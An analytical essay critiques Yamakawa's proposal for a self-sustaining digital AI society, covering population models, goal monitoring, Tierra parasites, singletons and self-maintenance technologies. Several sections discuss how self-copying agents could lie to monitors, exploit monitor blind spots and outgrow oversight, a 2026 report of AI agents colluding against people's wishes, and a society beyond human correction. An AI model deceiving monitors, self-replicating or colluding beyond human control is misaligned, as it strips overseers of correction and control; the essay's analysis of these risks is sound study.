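Yamakawa supports the claim that the most intelligent life form tends to rule by pointing out that humans control tigers and elephants. This is good evidence that intelligence brings power, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings good judgement, and very intelligent people designed the nuclear weapons he worries about.

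The requirement that the wisest should rule could also destabilize the digital society. If a ruler's position becomes unstable when somebody more intelligent appears, this should happen every time the society designs a more intelligent generation. Yamakawa could reply that the society as a whole is the ruler and that its members have no position to lose. That would work only if older members accepted losing influence, which he doubts humans would do.

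### The law of similarity and other causes of conflict

Yamakawa attributes conflict between groups partly to the "law of similarity", the tendency of humans and animals to prefer those who resemble them in appearance, beliefs or values. He argues that this tendency exists partly because animals breed within their own species and so tend to protect potential mates. The other reason he gives is that individuals who differ find it harder to communicate, and they become suspicious when they can't be sure of each other's intentions. He compares this to offensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states become more aggressive because they can never be certain what other states intend.

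Breeding seems a weak explanation for humans. All people belong to one species, so a preference for possible mates can't explain why they divide themselves by nation or religion. Members of the same species also tend to be each other's closest competitors, because they need the same food and mates. Communication is a better explanation, although two countries that understand each other perfectly can still compete for the same river.

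Yamakawa also attributes conflict to "partial optimisation", in which each individual does what is best for itself in its own surroundings. Suppose ten boats fish in a lake that can sustain a total catch of 100 tonnes a year. If one boat raises its catch from 10 tonnes to 15, its owner gets all of the extra fish, but the damage to the stock affects all ten owners. If every owner does the same, the fish may disappear. Yamakawa thinks this behaviour worked tolerably well for life as a whole until technology made conflicts dangerous enough to destroy everyone.

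### Does life multiply without limit?

Yamakawa expects any species to multiply as long as resources are available. He argues that genes for restraint can't spread through a population, because greedy rivals will overwhelm a thrifty group.

His own footnote complicates this. It notes that some species have adapted to crowded conditions by investing more in fewer offspring, and cites r/K selection theory. The letters come from a standard equation for population growth:

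growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K),

where N is the size of the population, r is its maximum growth rate and K is the number that the environment can support. Suppose r is 0.1 and K is 1,000. A population of 10 grows by almost 10% a year, a population of 900 grows by only 1%, and a population of 1,000 doesn't grow at all. When the environment is nearly full, parents who raise a few strong offspring can do better than parents who produce many weak ones. Elephants, for example, usually have one calf at a time.

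The footnote therefore counts against the idea that all living things multiply as fast as they can, but not against the idea that they compete. Elephants have few calves and still compete for food and water.

Human birth rates are a bigger problem for the argument. Women worldwide had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. Birth rates have generally fallen most where people are richest, the opposite of what one would expect if people multiplied whenever they had the resources. Japan's population has been shrinking for well over a decade.

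Yamakawa could reply that the decline may not last. If some groups continue to have many children, and their children do the same, those groups will make up a growing share of the population. He could also say that a smaller population can waste as much if each person uses more.

War doesn't require a growing population. Russia's population was falling when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If states fight over territory, status or security even when their populations are shrinking, then an end to exponential self-replication would not by itself bring peace among humans or machines.

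### Seven problems and seven digital answers

Yamakawa traces the larger problems to seven concrete ones and argues that digital technology can solve each. He combines the seven solutions into three conditions for a lasting society: wisdom, cooperation and thrift.

| Problem in biological life | Digital answer | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms can make new bodies and brains only by reproducing | Machines can build hardware to any design, for instance with a 3D printer | Wisdom |
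| Evolution tests designs on living individuals, so it can search only near existing ones | Simulations can test very different designs before anyone builds them | Wisdom |
| Organisms share design data only within their species | The whole society shares and reuses design data | Wisdom and cooperation |
| Unreliable communication causes suspicion and division | Digital communication is reliable and can include shared memory | Cooperation |
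| Brains are limited in size and speed | Computers offer fast, high-capacity computation | Cooperation |
| Intelligent individuals try to stay active because they can't restart after death | Individuals can go dormant and become active on demand | Cooperation and thrift |
| Life keeps genetic information only by copying whole organisms | Computers can store data cheaply, without excessive duplication | Thrift |

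The contrast is mostly right, though some rows exaggerate it. Bacteria take up genes from other species. Humans share designs through speech and writing, and Yamakawa acknowledges in another footnote that intelligent animals can pass on knowledge this way. The freedom to build any hardware requires factories that can run without people, which Yamakawa thinks could be more than a century away.

### Wisdom

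Yamakawa calls the first condition "sage". Agents would design better hardware for their successors, who would use it to design still better hardware, and so on. They could combine ideas from any design in the society and explore many options in simulation. Agents with different abilities could also form more creative teams.

Simulation would be a great advantage because agents could reject bad designs before building them, whereas in evolution living animals suffer from the bad designs. But a simulation is useful only to the extent that it represents the world accurately. Agents that search through millions of designs may well find some that succeed by exploiting an error in the simulation, and these would fail once built.

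A more basic gap is that Yamakawa treats greater intelligence, which all three answers give the society, as if it would also make the society wise enough to govern dangerous technology. An agent could be excellent at designing chips and still take reckless risks. He hopes a common goal will guide this intelligence, so the diagram's account of wisdom depends heavily on whether the society can keep that goal.

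### Cooperation

Yamakawa argues that a digital society would be more tolerant than a human one, because agents with very different bodies could still understand each other and would have no breeding group to protect. It could also plan for the good of the whole, because agents would share and monitor their goals so that each one served the common goal, and would have enough computing power to work out how their plans fit together. If every agent were convinced that the others had acceptable goals, none would need to attack first.

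He admits that reliable communication may not always be enough for trust. A reliable channel carries lies as accurately as the truth. Shared memory would help more, because agents could check what others know instead of relying on what they say. But good communication also makes it easier for a group to act against everyone else. The AI agents that METR investigated in 2026 cooperated with one another in a way that people did not want.

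More computing power may not make planning as easy as Yamakawa suggests either. A society of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs whose plans could conflict, and a society of 1,000 has 499,500, about a hundred times as many. More intelligent agents can also make more complicated plans, which are harder for others to predict. If every agent's computing power doubles, it isn't obvious that they will understand each other any better.

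On-demand activation might help because the society could keep the number of active agents small. The society could also suspend an agent whose work conflicted with something more important, as long as the agent expected to return and didn't resist.

### Thrift

Yamakawa calls the third condition "knowing contentment", which means using only as much as one needs. Dormant agents use very little energy, and the society can store their data without keeping them alive.

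Suppose a society has 1,000 agents that each use 1 kilowatt when active and 1 watt when dormant. The society uses 1,000 kilowatts when all of them are active but about 21 kilowatts when only 2% are, a saving of nearly 98%.

But dormancy lowers the society's energy use only if the society does not use the saved energy for more computation. If it gives each of the 20 active agents 50 times as much hardware, its power use returns to 1,000 kilowatts. Yamakawa's first condition gives it a reason to do that, since he expects its intelligence to keep growing. He does not explain how the society would decide that it was intelligent enough.

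His comparison of storage methods is also a little unfair to biology. He considers it wasteful that every member of a species carries largely the same genetic information. But a cell needs its DNA to function, not just to preserve the information, and an active digital agent would need a copy of its program for the same reason. Digital storage also needs upkeep. Hard disks often fail within about a decade, so somebody has to keep copying the data onto new ones.

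Duplication also makes life robust, as Yamakawa and Matsuo themselves argue. A society that kept only the minimum number of copies would save resources but have less protection against accidents.

### What the society would look like

Most members would be dormant until the society needed them for particular tasks, such as production and maintenance. Yamakawa expects three groups to remain active all the time so that the society can respond to changes in its environment:

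- Agents that maintain, create and share goals.
- Agents that look after the stored data of individuals, and design or reactivate individuals when necessary.
- Agents that pass on knowledge and develop science and technology.

This division of labour makes sense for a society that wants to save energy. It also concentrates power in a small minority, since the active groups control the goals, the records and the technology, and dormant members can't object. Yamakawa doesn't say how members would move in and out of these groups, or who could suspend a keeper of the records.

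None of the three groups in the diagram has the job of defending the society against faulty or malicious programs. Monitoring each other's goals would catch some of them, but a program can do great damage without having any goals.

### Problems that digitisation could create

Yamakawa proposes a solution to each of his 17 problems, but he doesn't ask what new problems the solutions might cause, as Hatamura and his colleagues recommend. They could tie up their boot, walk a few steps and try again, but a digital society that took control of the world's technology might not get another attempt, so the question matters more in its case.

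None of the five limitations that Yamakawa and Matsuo listed in 2023 concerned the dangers of making life digital.

Shared design data could give many agents the same flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. On average ten will fail each year, and the chance that all of them fail in the same year is practically zero. If instead they all rely on one shared component, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing every agent to fail, the average is still ten failures a year, but there is a 63% chance that the whole society will fail within a century.

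Yamakawa wants a diverse society, and agents with different designs would often fail in different ways, but they could still fail together if they shared a component. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers at organizations as different as airlines, hospitals and banks.

Someone could also corrupt a shared design on purpose. A harmful mutation in an organism can spread only to its descendants or, in some species, to others that take up its genes. But if all agents in a society reuse the same library of designs, one corrupted design could reach every new agent almost at once. Reliable communication would speed this up, and agents with shared memory would be especially exposed.

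Fast copying is another danger. The human population took 48 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion. A program that copied itself once an hour could go from one copy to more than a billion in 30 hours, if it found enough computers to run on. A program doesn't need to be intelligent to spread quickly. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself much more often than he had intended, and it made thousands of computers on the early internet almost unusable.

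Engineers know how to reduce these risks. The society could keep two separate design libraries, for example, with half of its members relying on each. If each library has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw every year, and the society can rebuild a lost half before the next year, the chance of losing everything in a century falls from 63% to about 1%. The society could also store dormant agents offline, where an infection couldn't reach them, and restart them after the danger had passed, as long as they didn't have the same flaw.

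But these precautions would take away some of the advantages in Yamakawa's table. Separate libraries mean that agents can't freely reuse every design. Spare copies use more resources, and limits on communication make it harder to build trust. Two groups that don't share their designs would be like two species. If separation and duplication help life to survive, Yamakawa's digital society might need some of the features of biological life that he wants it to leave behind.

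### Actual biology and ideal machines

Yamakawa's comparison is also uneven, because it sets biological life as it is, with its wars, waste and suspicion, against a digital society as it could be if everything worked. A human society whose members all served one goal and could trust each other completely would be peaceful too. If we compared actual machines with actual organisms, we would have to include software bugs, computer viruses and the fact that no digital society can yet maintain itself.

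It would be better to compare how easily digital agents and humans could reach the ideal. Yamakawa has a reasonable case that digital agents could reach it more easily. An agent that can restart has less to fear from losing its place, and designers can inspect and change a program in ways that they can't change a person. But his diagram includes no rejected alternatives, such as better agreements between states or limits on dangerous technology, so it can't show that a digital society is the best solution to his top-level problem.

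The argument that greed defeats restraint is also a problem for the right-hand side of the diagram. Yamakawa uses it to explain why thrifty genes can't take over among organisms, but it would apply equally to two digital societies competing for the same energy, or to a thrifty society with a greedy faction. If the argument is sound, thrift depends on the absence of serious rivals, and running on a digital computer doesn't guarantee that.

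Yamakawa comes close to accepting this in the 2024 paper, where he writes that if digital life forms replicated exponentially, their competition for resources could lead to a devastating conflict. Peace is therefore supposed to depend on the rule of making members on demand. Digital technology makes this rule possible but also very easy to break.

The abstract of the 2023 paper seems to recommend moving to "a digital life society based on exponential self-replication", and the preprint server's record of Yamakawa and Matsuo has the same wording. In the body of the paper, however, the society would move away from exponential self-replication and design its members on demand. The phrase in the abstract is probably a drafting mistake, since the rest of the argument depends on that move.

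### Replies and later work

When Yamakawa published the 2024 paper on LessWrong, it drew one comment. The commenter found it an interesting point of view but did not examine the diagram, and mostly described what kind of digital successors humans should want. The commenter thought these successors should be fully human in mind and emotion, and that people should pause any that turn out to be dangerous instead of deleting them.

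Two of the reader's worries are relevant to the diagram. One was that digital beings might face harsh economic competition and sacrifice their own values to become more efficient. This could happen in a society whose agents are all easy to copy, and it resembles the conflict Yamakawa hopes to avoid. The other was that AI might improve or replicate itself so quickly that it threatened humanity. The reader proposed that several teams monitor the world's data centres and one another, so that safety wouldn't depend on a single group.

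Yamakawa's later work no longer presents cooperation mainly as a benefit of being digital. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) propose research into how ethical norms might form among different kinds of intelligence and how people could guide this process. They write that humanity's long-term survival depends on whether superintelligence develops such norms, which implies that superintelligence might not develop them.

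*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a 2025 text from the same movement, includes the idea of using the most advanced AI systems as an "immune system" for a society of diverse intelligences. This is a better answer to corrupted designs and runaway copying than anything in the diagram. But an immune system must run constantly, so the society would need a fourth group of permanently active members. These guards would also need their own designs, since guards built from the shared library could have the same flaws as the agents they were guarding.

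## Keeping a common goal when some members copy themselves

Guards can protect a society only if they can tell a faulty member from a healthy one. In Yamakawa's society, they would do this mainly by comparing goals. Every member's goals must serve one common goal, labelled A, and a "distributed goal management system" checks that they do. Yamakawa introduced the system to stop agents with different tasks from fighting one another, and it is less suited to dealing with members that ignore A and copy themselves.

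### How the distributed goal management system works

*Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (Yamakawa, 2019) proposed the system as a way to keep an AI society running stably, the first of its three conditions for AI to keep the peace among humans. In the paper's first example, a program looks for the best settings for a game-playing AI by testing many in parallel on the same computers. The settings don't compete for computing time because they have no goals of their own. But agents scattered across a planet need their own goals because they have to react quickly to local events and may lose contact with one another, and those goals will sometimes conflict.

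Suppose A is to make a planet habitable. The system would work roughly like this:

1. Every agent holds A and derives its own goals from it. One agent decides to melt ice for water, and another decides to heat a greenhouse.
2. The agents tell each other their goals and discover that both need the same power station.
3. A third agent judges which use of the power would do more for A. Both agents have to accept the ruling.
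4. If an agent can't make its goals consistent with A, another agent works out new goals and assigns them.
5. Agents check their own goals and monitor those of others. If a goal looks dangerous and there is no time for discussion, they can suspend the action or shut the agent down temporarily.

Agents with different bodies and experience may interpret the same goal differently, so Yamakawa would choose arbitrators and monitors that can understand the goals involved. Yamakawa and Matsuo kept the basic design in 2023. They spread the work over many members so that the system would survive losing some of them, and they still allowed members to compete over how best to serve A.

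This could settle disputes among agents that accept A. But the 2019 paper assumes that agents act in good faith, so monitors can believe what an agent tells them about its goals. An agent that ignored A could report an acceptable goal and do something else. The monitors would then have to watch its behaviour, such as how many copies of it were running and how much electricity those copies used. This may be easier than checking its goals, because copies need hardware.

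An agent could also start copying itself without intending to betray the others. Yamakawa writes that most goals end when the agent achieves them or finds them impossible, but survival remains a sub-goal for as long as the agent exists and sometimes becomes too dominant. An agent might make a few backups to serve A more reliably, and then keep making more.

### How a copier could spread

The proposal rests on Yamakawa and Matsuo's argument that greedy rivals overwhelm thrifty groups among organisms. The main objection is that a single member that copied itself for its own sake might overwhelm a thrifty digital society in the same way.

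Suppose one member in a million is a copier that ignores A, and copiers multiply 1% faster per round than everyone else. A round is the time it takes to make a new generation of copies. After *t* rounds, the ratio of copiers to other members is

R(t) = 0.000001 × 1.01^t.

The two groups are equal in size when 1.01^t reaches one million, which takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 rounds. Copiers stay below one in 10,000 for about the first 460 rounds and reach about 1% after 926. A society that first noticed them at 1% would have about 460 rounds left, a third of the total, before the groups were equal.

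Now suppose monitors remove a fraction *d* of the copiers in every round. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.01 × (1 − d) per round, so copiers decline if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/1.01, or just over 0.99%. Faster copiers leave less time and require more removals:

| Copiers' advantage per round | Rounds until they equal the rest | Removal rate needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 13,800 | 0.1% |
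| 1% | About 1,390 | 0.99% |
| 10% | About 145 | 9.1% |
| 100% | About 20 | 50% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for software that can find free hardware, since copying a program can take minutes.

Removing 1% of slow copiers per round is barely enough, because the ratio of copiers to others then falls by only 0.01% per round. If the monitors stopped working for 100 rounds, the ratio would grow by a factor of 2.7. Reversing that growth would take nearly 10,000 rounds at 1% removal, but only about 97 at 2%. At 2%, the monitors could be out of action almost half the time and copiers would still decline.

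More monitoring doesn't help against copiers that the monitors can't recognise. If all monitors share a design with a blind spot, *d* is zero for any copier in that blind spot, however many monitors there are. Suppose only one copier in a thousand is undetectable, so that undetectable copiers start as one in a billion members of the society. They would still equal the rest of the society in number after about 2,080 rounds.

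Monitors with different designs would be safer. If three designs each independently missed 10% of the possible kinds of copier, only 0.1% would escape all three. However, Yamakawa predicts that agents will tend to team up with others of similar design, because similar designs suggest similar goals. Members of such teams would be poor monitors of one another. Yamakawa also notes that these teams have few conflicts but are vulnerable to changes in their environment.

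The calculation leaves out two things that favour the society. The first is that a new copier can die out by chance. In simple models of population genetics, a single new variant with a 1% advantage does so about 98% of the time, so around 50 copiers might have to appear before one took hold. Chance is much less likely to eliminate a copier that doubles in every round.

Control of hardware also affects which members can copy themselves. In a society that runs members on demand, an ordinary member might be unable to start a single copy of itself, while the agents that look after stored members could start many. The society would therefore need to watch those agents most closely.

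### Parasites in Tierra

Programs that exploit other programs can arise by accident. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an artificial world that Ray built as a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Programs in Tierra competed for processor time and memory, which Ray, a biologist, compared to energy and space.

Ray started by writing one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. When about 375 copies had filled 80% of the memory, a "reaper" began to remove programs, generally starting with the oldest or those that made the most errors. Mutations were random changes to single bits.

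A program could write only in its own space but could read and run its neighbours' code, which made parasites possible. In one case, changing a single bit made a program treat its middle as its end, so it copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the code for copying but could reproduce by running a neighbour's. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which would have taken Ray's laptop less than an hour.

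Other kinds of program then evolved:

| Kind of program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Immune host | 79 | Copied itself and resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| Resistant parasite | 51 | Got round the host's immunity |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and made parasites copy it too |
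| Cooperator | 61 | Could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Took control as it passed between cooperators |

Immune host programs can suppress parasites, at least for a while. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two immune hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out. In some runs, immune hosts dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing.

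According to an article in the archive of Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Austria, immune hosts made parasites lose the information about their own size and location. The hosts also lost this information about themselves, so they had to measure themselves again before every copy. Parasites that did the same could get round the defence. Ray tested 15 parasites of 51 instructions against an immune host. Only one could survive alongside it, but that was enough to bring parasites back.

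The hyper-parasites were more effective. When a parasite ran their code, they replaced its record of its size and location with theirs, so that it copied them from then on. This drove parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. These relatives evolved to cooperate, and then cheaters a third of the ancestor's size invaded.

Tierra's programs had no common goal and nobody monitored them, so Tierra does not test Yamakawa's system. The outcome also depended on Ray's rules. Small parasites flourished when the rules for sharing processor time favoured short programs. When the rules treated all sizes alike, the long runs eventually filled with programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. The designers of a digital society could choose rules that don't reward copying, if they foresaw which rules would reward it.

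Tierra shows how useful sharing can become a weakness. Its parasites exploited the freedom to run other programs' code, and Yamakawa wants every design in the society to be open for reuse. A member that couldn't copy itself could still multiply if it got the society's design and activation services to copy it.

Conrad, Iseli and Pirovino, who modelled some of the earliest forms of life, say that copying genomes always produces genetic parasites. Digital copying is much more accurate, and error checks can catch nearly all random changes. In Yamakawa's society, members would more likely start copying themselves because of a bad design, learning or their own reasoning, and comparing each copy with its original would not detect any of these causes.

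Removing every parasite might also do harm by reducing diversity. Ray put self-copying programs of 20 sizes together without mutations, and only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million. Parasites seem to have kept the best competitors from taking over. A society that valued diversity as much as Yamakawa's does might have to protect it in some other way.

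### How bodies restrain their cells

The human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and any cell that divided faster than its neighbours could spread at their expense. Bodies have several defences against this. Damaged cells often stop dividing or destroy themselves, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills some of those that become cancerous. Each new person also develops from a single fertilised egg, so parents' cancers almost never pass to their children.

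Insect societies have defences too. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, but other workers usually eat them, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen.

These cases show that Yamakawa and Matsuo's premise is too strong. Fast copiers don't always win, even when copying benefits them in the short run, because a group can restrain its own members. This helps their proposal, since a thrifty digital society might restrain its members too. It also weakens their case against biological life, since organisms can also evolve restraint.

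But bodies do not always succeed, and cancer causes about one in six human deaths. Bodies' defences against cancer also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, as animals that died young of it left fewer offspring. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, whereas humans have one. Yamakawa describes a single society, so there would be no failed societies for it to learn from and no others to carry on if it collapsed.

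A digital society might have a substitute for starting again from one egg. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could preserve complicated values indefinitely by correcting errors in their data, and that resetting them to an earlier state could undo any drift in their goals. A body can't reset a tumour in this way. But the society would need a stored version that no copier had altered, and the power to carry out the reset after copiers had become common, when they might control much of the hardware.

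### Does the society need a singleton?

Policing its own members would not protect the society from a greedier rival, such as another digital society or a group that had left to escape the rules.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry that competition might gradually replace beings that care about things people value, such as play and friendship, with beings that only work and reproduce. He considered two ways to control this. People could prevent the unwanted kinds from arising, or change the conditions so that the valued kinds reproduced more successfully, for instance by taxing the others. Removing copiers is an example of the second approach, because it lowers their fitness.

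Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule, could control evolution in this way. Without one, any independent group that refused the policy could outgrow those that followed it. Bostrom (2006) adds in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not.

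A singleton can consist of many agents. Yamakawa's society has one common goal, binding rulings and the ability to shut members down, so it would be a singleton if no outside power could challenge it. Yamakawa calls his proposal consistent with philosopher Émile Torres's "friendly supersingleton", a single global power that would protect people in exchange for their right to govern. He thinks his version is more feasible because it could start with ordinary AI and human operators.

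Assadi thinks competitive pressure might also be stopped without a world government. Strong agreements among several powers could work, if each could trust the others to keep them. So could a strong advantage for defenders, because a thrifty society that nobody could conquer would be free to ignore its greedy neighbours. Without a world government, such agreements or a defensive advantage, it is hard to see what would prevent competition from shaping the future in ways that almost nobody would have chosen.

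The chance that all three protections fail is a rough lower limit on the risk, assuming that competition is bound to prevail without them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that strong agreements then fail as well, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no great advantage. The risk would be at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Assadi does not endorse any particular figure, but someone who considers the risk negligible has to be very confident about at least one of the protections.

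Assadi uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. The example supports Yamakawa's premise about greedy rivals.

However, disadvantageous choices can survive for a long time. In one of Assadi's examples, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and they have apparently not lost out to rivals as a result. Technology may have been changing too quickly for competition to eliminate such practices. A thrifty digital society might likewise be safe while technology advanced quickly, but become more vulnerable when progress slowed.

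### Takahashi's four scenarios

Whether any AI could become a singleton depends on physical and technical limits. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four possible outcomes:

- Singleton: one AI keeps improving itself until it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Takahashi calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
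- Multipolar: a singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or interactions among AI systems prevent it. This could still change.
- Ecosystem: technical limits keep every AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Many AI systems depend on one another, and nobody can shut them all down because people rely on them, as they do on power grids.
- Upper bound: AI designed by humans never learns to act without their instructions.

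Six constraints determine which of these outcomes is possible.

| Constraint | What could hold AI back | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Handling unfamiliar situations alone may be too hard or expensive to build | If AI can't overcome it, the upper-bound scenario is likely |
| Improving its own structure | A design may be too tangled to improve part by part | If AI overcomes it, AI could surpass humans even if human designers can't get it there directly |
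| Thermodynamic efficiency | Erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature | Computing far beyond human level could need a great deal of energy |
| Updating physical infrastructure | Better hardware may require slow physical experiments | Self-improvement takes longer, which gives rivals time to catch up |
| Relative advantage | Predicting rivals can take enormously more computing for a small gain | A small lead is not enough for a singleton |
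| Locality | No signal travels faster than light | An AI spread over a large area can't respond quickly as a whole |

In Takahashi's account, a singleton has to overcome or avoid all six. Relative advantage is a particularly demanding condition. If predicting a rival one step further ahead took ten times as much computing, an AI with 1,000 times its rival's computing power could see only three steps further. Takahashi still allows that an AI could gain a large lead by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up.

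Distance also limits monitoring. News of copiers in a colony near the closest star would take more than four years to reach monitors on Earth. If copiers had a 1% advantage in each one-hour round, they could grow from one in a million to half of the colony in 58 days. The colony would need its own monitors with the authority to act alone, and nobody on Earth could quickly correct them if they failed.

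Agreement among distant members is also hard to guarantee. Takahashi cites a computer science theorem showing that a single failed process can prevent a distributed group from reaching agreement in finite time. In practice, a group can often wait until the failed process recovers, but a society trying to stop a member that copies itself quickly may not have time to wait.

The upper-bound scenario looks much less plausible than it did in 2018, because AI agents now carry out long tasks with little instruction. Choosing among the other three is harder. Takahashi assumes that inventions spread and that differences in power usually even out, which favours the ecosystem scenario over a singleton. If these assumptions are wrong, an early leader could have a better chance of becoming a singleton than we would expect from the six constraints.

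Takahashi suggests that whether a singleton or a multipolar world emerges may depend on whether designers can limit the tendency of AI systems to acquire resources. This is the most interesting branch for Yamakawa's proposal, because the society it describes depends on the same kind of limit to remain thrifty. If designers can build the limit reliably into every powerful AI, several societies might live side by side. If they can't, the thrifty society would have to dominate its rivals or be able to defend itself against them, though domination would be odd for a society that takes only what it needs.

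### Who sets goal A, and who could correct it?

In the 2019 thought experiment, humans choose A before sending the agents to another planet. An AI that kept the peace on Earth would need a goal that people everywhere could accept. Yamakawa suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a starting point, but some of the 17 goals can conflict, such as economic growth and climate protection. Somebody would have to decide how to weight them, and Yamakawa warns that human operators might influence the system's rulings arbitrarily.

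Yamakawa and Matsuo don't explain whether the permanently active members that manage the society's goals could change the common goal, A. If they could, a small group would have power over everyone's purpose, but otherwise any mistake in A might last as long as the society.

The goal management system would not find such a mistake, because it only checks whether other goals are consistent with A. Better monitoring would only make the society pursue the wrong goal more efficiently. Suppose the designers want a habitable planet but define A as an average surface temperature of 15°C. An agent that heated the planet but left the air poisonous would pass every check, while one that diverted power to making oxygen would fail, and the monitors might suspend it.

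Humans would probably struggle to correct the mistake from outside. Yamakawa wrote in 2024 that digital societies would be too large and complex for people to understand, and that it would be fundamentally unfeasible for humans to manage them. If A had been wrong from the beginning, a reset wouldn't help, and Assadi's error correction would preserve the mistake.

Members couldn't simply vote on a new goal. Yamakawa points out that counting the programs that agree with an opinion is meaningless when programs can be copied indefinitely. A member that doubled its numbers 20 times could outvote a million others. He proposes instead that the society collect a variety of plans, predict how much each would contribute to the common goals, and choose the best. This is a sensible way to choose means, but it can't be used to judge A, because A is the standard the plans are judged by.

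Even an agreed correction would take time to reach everyone. When part of a network loses contact, its members have to either wait or act on information that may be out of date. Dormant members would also restart with the old version of A, and could bring back the mistake unless the society updated them before they did any work.

The society would therefore need some members that could judge results without relying on A, for instance by asking people on the planet whether they could breathe. But the monitors might struggle to tell these critics from members that had abandoned A for selfish reasons. If the monitors suspended both, nobody would be left to report that A was wrong.

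One solution would be to let members criticise A without letting them make copies. Critics could examine results, publish objections and ask for a review, but they couldn't control how new members are designed or activated. A dishonest critic could still mislead the others, but it couldn't gain influence by copying itself. Monitors could then tolerate disagreement about A and concentrate on unauthorised copying, which they can detect by counting running programs and measuring the power they use.

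## What an AI society would need to maintain itself physically

Each copy of an AI program needs a computer and electricity, and a digital society without people would have to supply both for itself. Copying the software to another machine can take minutes, but building the machine takes mines, chip factories and power stations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes how robots would have to dig up very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, then put up buildings and power plants for the chips. A superintelligent program might be unable to do any of this even if it understood how.

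Existing hardware also needs constant attention. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on diagnosing faulty machines, reports that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, or 80 to 96 a day. Suppose each machine holds eight chips and each failure disables one machine. If nobody made repairs, half of the 12,500 machines would be out of action in about 100 days. The real decline would be slower because software can fix some failures.

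### Yamakawa's 21 self-sustaining technologies

Yamakawa asked ChatGPT which technologies AI and robots would need to persist for a long time without human help, and it listed ten categories. He then used further conversation and his own knowledge to arrive at 21 technologies in five groups.

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Self-repair; self-diagnosis; manufacturing and timely replacement; spare parts and materials handling; robustness and security; physical protection; self-replication |
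| Resources | Sustainable energy supply; energy efficiency; resource acquisition |
| Recognition and sensing | Recognising objects and events; advanced sensors |
| Learning and adaptation | Evolutionary computing (improving designs by variation and selection); self-supervised learning (from unlabelled data); reinforcement learning (from rewards); transfer learning (applying old knowledge to new tasks) |
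| Communication and cooperation | Communication technology; communication between agents; ethical judgement by human standards; ethical judgement by AI standards; constructing new ethical standards |

Manufacturing includes predicting when hardware will wear out, keeping semiconductor factories running and preserving the expertise to assemble their machinery. Resource acquisition means finding energy and materials, extracting them and processing them into a usable form. Self-replication means making new hardware equivalent to the system's own, installing the software and getting the new system to work. It depends on manufacturing and resource acquisition, since a system can't build hardware without factories and materials.

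Some items on the list may be unnecessary. A society might manage without evolutionary computing if it had other ways to improve its designs, and it wouldn't need to judge by human ethical standards to survive where there were no humans. The list also omits manual dexterity, although repair, manufacturing and mining all require machines that can handle objects.

### How language models rated the difficulty

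Yamakawa then had language models rate how hard it would be to achieve each technology under four conditions:

- Full support: people help and oversee the AI on the spot.
- Remote support: people supply resources and operate equipment from a distance.
- No support on Earth: a group of AI systems develops the technology alone.
- No support in space: the AI systems work alone near Earth, but people have already solved the basic problems of building a facility there.

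The ratings ran from 1 to 5 in steps of half a level.

| Level | State of the technology | Time to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solutions already exist | A few months to several years |
| 2 | Partial solutions exist | Several years to a decade |
| 3 | Some experiments have worked, but commercial use is distant | A few decades |
| 4 | Solutions exist in theory but are hard to build | Several decades to a century |
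| 5 | Nobody knows a solution | Possibly more than a century |

He did this five times, with these results for AI systems that had no human support:

| Run | Language model | On Earth | In space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ChatGPT 4, from an earlier study | A century or more for many technologies | More than a century |
| B | ChatGPT 3.5 | A century or more for many technologies | More than a century |
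| C | ChatGPT 4 | Several decades to a century for most | More than a century |
| D | Gemini | Several decades to a century for most | More than a century |
| E | Gemini | Harder than in space | A few decades for most |

In runs A to D, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased and were highest in space. Self-replication, resource acquisition and ethics were among the hardest technologies. Even with full support, the whole process could take several decades, and with remote support many technologies would take just under a century. In run E the order was reversed, with full human support rated hardest and space easiest, though self-replication and ethics still had high ratings.

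### Problems with the ratings

The ratings come from what Yamakawa calls the models' "common sense". A "4" for self-repair is a plausible number that the model generated from its training text. The model did not list the parts of a repair robot, estimate the robot's cost or test a design.

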